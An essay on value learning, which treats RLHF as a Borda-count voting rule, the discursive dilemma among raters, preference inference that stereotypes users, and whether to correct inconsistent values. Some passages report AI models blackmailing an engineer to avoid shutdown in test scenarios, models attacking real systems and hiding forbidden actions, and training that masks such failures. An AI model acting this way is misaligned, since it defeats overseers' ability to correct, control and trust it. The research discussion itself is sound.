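Value learning means building an AI system's goals or standards from evidence about what people value. The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. First, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to score responses in a way that matches those choices as closely as possible. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score highly. In a variant called Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and another language model makes most of the comparisons.

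Developers can't ask every person about every situation, so they have to infer many answers from a few and combine many people's values into one system. Both steps are easier if values come in bundles.

### Guessing what a user has not said

An assistant that books travel, drafts letters and picks out news for someone makes many small choices that depend on that person's values. Few people would use it if it asked about every choice. Constraint lets it guess some of a person's views from others, and its guesses are more accurate when the correlations are stronger. Suppose two yes-or-no questions each split the public evenly. An assistant that knows a person's answer to one could guess the other correctly 55 per cent of the time if the answers correlate at 0.10, and 70 per cent of the time if they correlate at 0.40.

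More answers help, up to a point. Suppose the assistant knows $k$ of a user's opinions, and all of them correlate at $r$ with one another and with the opinion it wants to guess. Together they explain this share of the variance:

$$R^2=\frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If opinions correlate with one another at $r$, ten known opinions explain 5 per cent of the variance in another at $r=0.10$ and 35 per cent at $r=0.40$. The share never exceeds $r$, however many opinions are known. If an assistant had a user's views on a hundred subjects that correlate at 0.10, those views would still explain less than a tenth of the variance in views on another such subject. Asking directly about that subject would explain more, even if people answer carelessly. A question with a test-retest correlation of only 0.50 explains 25 per cent of the variance in later answers to the same question.

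A system that overestimates constraint will stereotype its users. Suppose the true correlation is $r$ but the assistant guesses as if it were $b$. If we measure both opinions in standard deviations from the average, the mean squared error of its guesses is

$$1-r^2+(b-r)^2$$

An assistant that treated every user as average would have an error of 1. So once $b$ is more than twice $r$, the assistant would do better not to guess. Bang and colleagues found that correlations across subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times too strong in simulated publics, a range that includes ratios both below and above two. A model might guess more cautiously about a real user than when playing a persona, but there is no strong reason to expect this.

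Exaggerating the correlation between views doesn't change which side of an issue a user is more likely to take, so it does no harm when the assistant only has to guess yes or no. It does harm when the assistant has to decide whether to check with the user. Suppose the assistant asks first unless it is at least 80 per cent sure. If the true correlation is 0.40, it should be 70 per cent sure, and would ask. If it believes the correlation is 0.80, it will be 90 per cent sure, act without asking, and be wrong about three users in ten. These are the users whose views don't fit the usual bundle, and the assistant will keep treating them wrongly on one subject after another.

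### Working from a user's own description

A system can avoid some of this by starting from what a person has said they want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested that approach in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models short written descriptions of someone's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels, and asked for prices in two ways. In one prompt, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, they presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the person was indifferent between them.

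The two kinds of answer should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $500 for one hotel room and $400 for another, and that the rooms cost $450 and $300. The user would gain $50 from the first room and $100 from the second, so the second room's price could rise by $50 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model instead answers that the price would have to fall by $20 before the user preferred the second room, a booking program's choice will depend on which question its programmer used.

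Ford and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times to average out random variation, then looked for any set of dollar values that could reproduce the averages. They tested nine combinations of subject and description. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted in any combination. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted in four of the nine. Qwen's answers presumably varied so much that 15 repetitions often couldn't establish a contradiction, so this result doesn't make it the most consistent model. It also had the largest remaining error on hotels, at 45 per cent of the typical price.

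For flights and apartments, the best-fitting values were off by 2 to 6 per cent of the price on average, an error many users would never notice. For hotels, they were off by 19 to 45 per cent. The two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 1 of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The audit used no human data, and people also contradict themselves about what they would pay, so we don't know whether the models did worse than the users they were standing in for. The researchers also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever they buy. And the audit concerns one described person at a time, so it measures neither constraint nor accuracy. But it does show that an assistant's estimate of what somebody values can depend on how a programmer phrases the request. I would expect estimates to be even less stable for trade-offs between privacy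 and safety, which, unlike hotel rooms, have no market prices to anchor the numbers.

### Consistent raters and an inconsistent majority

Combining many people's values raises a different problem, which would remain even if every one of them were perfectly consistent. Three raters are helping to train a system that moderates an online forum:

| | Harmful posts should be removed | This post is harmful | This post should be removed |
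|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No rater contradicts themselves. Rater 3, for example, might think a warning label is enough for a harmful post. Yet different majorities accept the rule, agree that the post falls under it, and refuse to apply it.

This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares it with older results about voting and restates List and Pettit's 2002 proof that no voting rule solves it in general. If a rule must accept any combination of raters who are each consistent, count all raters equally, and settle every statement in the same way from the raters' judgments on that statement alone, it will sometimes produce an inconsistent or incomplete set of judgments.

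Averaging numbers can produce inconsistent results just as counting votes can, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out for panels of experts. Suppose two raters agree that a post does 100 units of harm, but one expects it to hurt 100 people by 1 unit each and the other 10 people by 10 units each. Their average estimates are 55 people and 5.5 units each, which multiply to about 303 units of harm rather than 100.

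One way for a developer to avoid this problem is to let the raters vote on the rule and on whether the post is harmful, then derive the decision from those votes. The system then removes a post that two of the three raters wanted to keep. Another way is to let them vote only on removal, in which case the post stays up but the majority has no shared reason for keeping it. Constitutional AI resembles the first option because it collects principles, while ordinary human feedback resembles the second because it collects judgments on individual cases. The same three people could supply a constitution that requires removing the post and ratings that reward keeping it. A developer who used both would be training the model on contradictory guidance, even though each rater's own views are consistent.

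Constraint can remove the dilemma. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority judgments are consistent if the raters can be lined up so that, on every statement, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The three raters above can't be lined up this way. Each is alone on one of the statements, so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. If Rater 3 instead said no to all three statements, the order 1, 2, 3 would work. The majority's judgments would then match Rater 2's, because when an odd number of raters line up this way, the middle one is always in the majority.

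So if a public's opinions really did fall on a single left–right line, they would be easy to combine. High correlations alone don't guarantee this, because List's condition allows no exceptions, and most real publics fall far short of it. Even when the condition holds, a drawback is that the combined views are simply those of the middle person. Developers who replaced human raters with simulated ones would probably see fewer contradictions, but partly because simulated people's opinions fit together more tightly than real people's do.

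### What training on pooled ratings does

Ordinary human feedback never produces an openly inconsistent result, because the reward model gives each response one number and numbers always form a ranking. Disagreement in the feedback still affects that ranking, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how.

The usual method assumes that each response $a$ has a single utility $u(a)$, and that people prefer it to $b$ with probability

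$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

On this assumption, disagreement between raters is noise around a shared opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the case where raters want different things and the reward model has no information about which rater is which. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by how often each beats the others on average. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks it.

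The Borda count does not measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. In one published example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of users value a response with the grant information at 0 and a response without it at 1, while the other 20 per cent value them at 10 and 0. The response with the grant information is worth 2 on average, and the one without it 0.8. But the response without it wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so training pushes the chatbot towards leaving the grants out.

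No algorithm can fix this in general from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how strong people's preferences are. But the learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility if the variation between raters is independent and follows the same distribution for every response, and that distribution isn't too strange. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when raters differ by random slips, but risky when a minority cares intensely about particular responses. Ignoring intensity also has an advantage, since a system that obeyed whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

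Other voting rules would give other answers. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. B wins under a third method, which discards the narrowest of these majorities. Developers who train on pooled comparisons have in effect chosen the Borda count, usually without discussing it.

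Under the Borda count, adding a near-duplicate of one response can also change which response wins, and this matters for chatbots because their candidate responses are often near-duplicates. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response X to response Y, so X wins. If we then add a slightly worse copy of Y, which everyone ranks just below Y, and give two points for first place, one for second and none for third, X averages 1.2 points and Y averages 1.4. Y now wins, even though 60 per cent of raters still prefer X to Y.

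Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data, in which some raters had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Using prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving, they checked how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings made this mistake 4 per cent of the time, one trained only on helpfulness 52 per cent, and the pooled model 25 per cent. When the researchers instead estimated a range of possible scores for each response and judged it by the bottom of the range, the best version's rate fell to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Keeping information about the disagreement evidently helped, even though the method did not identify what the raters disagreed about.

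Conitzer and colleagues would make the voting rule explicit. A jury could rank the responses, and a chosen rule could combine the rankings before training begins. They also suggest training a model to predict how people with particular characteristics would rate a response, then combining the predictions for a representative sample. The second idea is cheaper, but it relies on the kind of guessing that stereotypes people. If the predicted raters are too typical of their groups, the combined ratings won't represent the actual public.

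*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that developers may mistake non-attitudes in ratings for a real diversity of values. In one collection of harm ratings, the least consistent raters judged content less harmful than the most consistent raters did. Pooling everyone's ratings therefore makes the average more lenient as well as noisier. Part of the gap could come from random answers, which average out near the middle of the scale and so lower the overall average wherever most content deserves a high rating. Giving inconsistent raters less weight would help in that case, but it would be a mistake if they were inconsistent because they could see two sides of a hard case.

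*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which developers see disagreement where people would accept either answer. In its example, 1957 and 1963 are both acceptable answers to a historical question, depending on how one frames it, but a method that picks one winner rewards only 1957. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that alignment is partly about finding fair principles for including people's different values. That seems right, but applying a fair principle still requires meaningful ratings.

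### Whether teaching a few values brings the rest

Developers can give a model examples of the values they want in only a tiny fraction of the situations it will encounter. If the model's values are linked, teaching it a few may be enough to instill the rest, although it may also pick up values the developers don't want. Developers have to teach and test each value individually if the values are separate.

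Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide the most direct evidence. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies would sometimes do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional scenarios that gave them the opportunity. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved in three such scenarios:

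| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons well about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour did little by themselves, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding good reasons made a large difference. The last row is the most surprising, because in that data the AI never faces a temptation itself but helps a user think one through. This data worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large about situations like the test.

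The advice also gave the best overall result in a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not noticeably improve the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this makes such training risky, because it hides a problem without removing it. In the terms of public opinion research, the test had been useful because behaviour in it correlated with behaviour elsewhere, and training on similar dilemmas broke that correlation.

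The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned principles and applied them or inferred what kind of character would write the training text. When the researchers left out the final step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to match Anthropic's published statement of its values, misbehaviour went back up to 19 per cent. The rewriting may have supplied better arguments or a more recognisable character. Some evidence favours the second explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and training on invented stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

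Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that developers can influence which broader values a model learns from examples of behaviour. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, and then on the examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. The examples alone therefore don't determine which values go together in a model. Developers who know which bundle of values they want could use this method to instil it, as could anyone who wants to instil a bad one.

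The success is far from complete. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (December 2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who worked on older models and mainly on one family of failures, and who also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly.

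Tight links between values would have drawbacks too. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on slanted answers about economics also moved its views on criminal justice and the environment, the same kind of spread that Kutasov and colleagues were pleased to see. A developer who wants honesty to carry over from chat to autonomous work, but doesn't want a view on taxes to carry over to policing, needs some links and not others. Separate values are safer in one respect, because a mistake in teaching one doesn't spread to the rest, but they are much harder to check. An auditor who tested a model's honesty only in conversation would learn little about its honesty when running a company's accounts.

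### Whether to correct people's inconsistencies

Suppose one person, Eve, gives the majority's answers from the forum example. She says that harmful posts should be removed, that this post is harmful, and that it should stay. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether a system that learns from her should treat one of these answers as a mistake, but they don't settle the question. Correcting her answers assumes that she has underlying "true" values, and they ask whether such values correspond to anything real.

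Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known proposal for looking past what people currently say. An AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, but only where those wishes agree. On this view, Eve's answers are provisional, and she might revise them if she thought more about them. Some evidence supports this. In McGuire's experiment, students became more consistent just from seeing related statements in one questionnaire, and some of the people whose contradictions Coppock and Green pointed out changed their answers to remove them.

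But nobody knows whether people's values would converge if they kept thinking. Eve might drop the rule if a friend first reminded her of posts she was glad to have read, and drop the exception if she first met the post's victims. If the order matters, there is no single set of values she would end up with. Making each person consistent also would not make them agree with one another, as the three raters show. Yudkowsky avoids contradictions by restricting the system to wishes people share, but that leaves it with less to act on, perhaps very little on the issues that divide people.

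In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub considers the choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human close, but would probably pick Claude's. This comparison makes sense only if a model's values are stable enough to extrapolate, which is doubtful when its answers change with the order of the options.

Could a system work out from behaviour alone which of Eve's answers was the mistake? Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that it could not. They describe a person's behaviour $\pi$ as the product of two unknowns, a set of goals $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns goals into actions, mistakes included:

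$$\pi=p(R)$$

Observers see only $\pi$, and many pairs produce the same $\pi$. Eve may want harmful posts removed but have made a mistake. She may have made every choice correctly and want an exception for posts like this one. She may even want the opposite of everything she chose and get every choice wrong. All three explanations predict the same answers, so collecting more answers can't show which one is right.

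Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do to break such ties, doesn't help here. "Eve wants whatever she does" is about as simple as an explanation can be, while the sensible account has to describe both her values and her weaknesses. An observer therefore has to add an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and that assumption is partly a judgment about values. Pooled ratings have the same ambiguity. In the mathematics of Siththaranjan and colleagues, a rater's lapse and a real difference in values are both treated as information missing from the reward model's input.

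The proof rules out only a system that learns human values from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, with no such assumption built in. People make these assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. For example, hardly anyone would say that Eve values whichever option appears first on the screen. Survey researchers also make one when they model an answer as a stable opinion plus error and treat whatever doesn't repeat as error.

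Pluralists object to correction for another reason. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that some of our deepest values conflict, and that more knowledge wouldn't reconcile them. Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), compared conflicts between values with conflicts between beliefs. If two of my beliefs can't both be true, I have reason to think one is false, and I needn't regret giving it up. But if I have to break a promise to help someone in danger, the promise still mattered, and I may reasonably regret breaking it. Perhaps Eve wants to protect readers from cruelty and also wants a grieving man to be able to speak. A system that reduced her answers to one rule would lose something she cares about.

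This defence doesn't cover every inconsistency. Converse's respondents who wanted more spending, lower taxes and a better balance may have valued all three, but a government still can't deliver them together. It also doesn't cover answers that change when somebody rewords the question. One way to tell mistakes from conflicting values is to show people both of their answers. Someone who withdraws one has probably found a mistake, while someone who stands by both and feels torn probably holds two values. This test assumes that people's second thoughts have more authority than their first. Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid assumptions of this kind, but most people would accept this one for themselves.

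A system can also leave some conflicts unresolved. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules that select several responses, which a chatbot could present together as typical answers, or separate AI systems for groups that disagree. Neither approach works everywhere, because a moderator has to keep Eve's post or remove it, and a national government may need one system for everyone. Someone then has to decide which of Eve's answers counts, and Conitzer and colleagues worry that people with that power could use "corrections" to get rid of feedback they find inconvenient.
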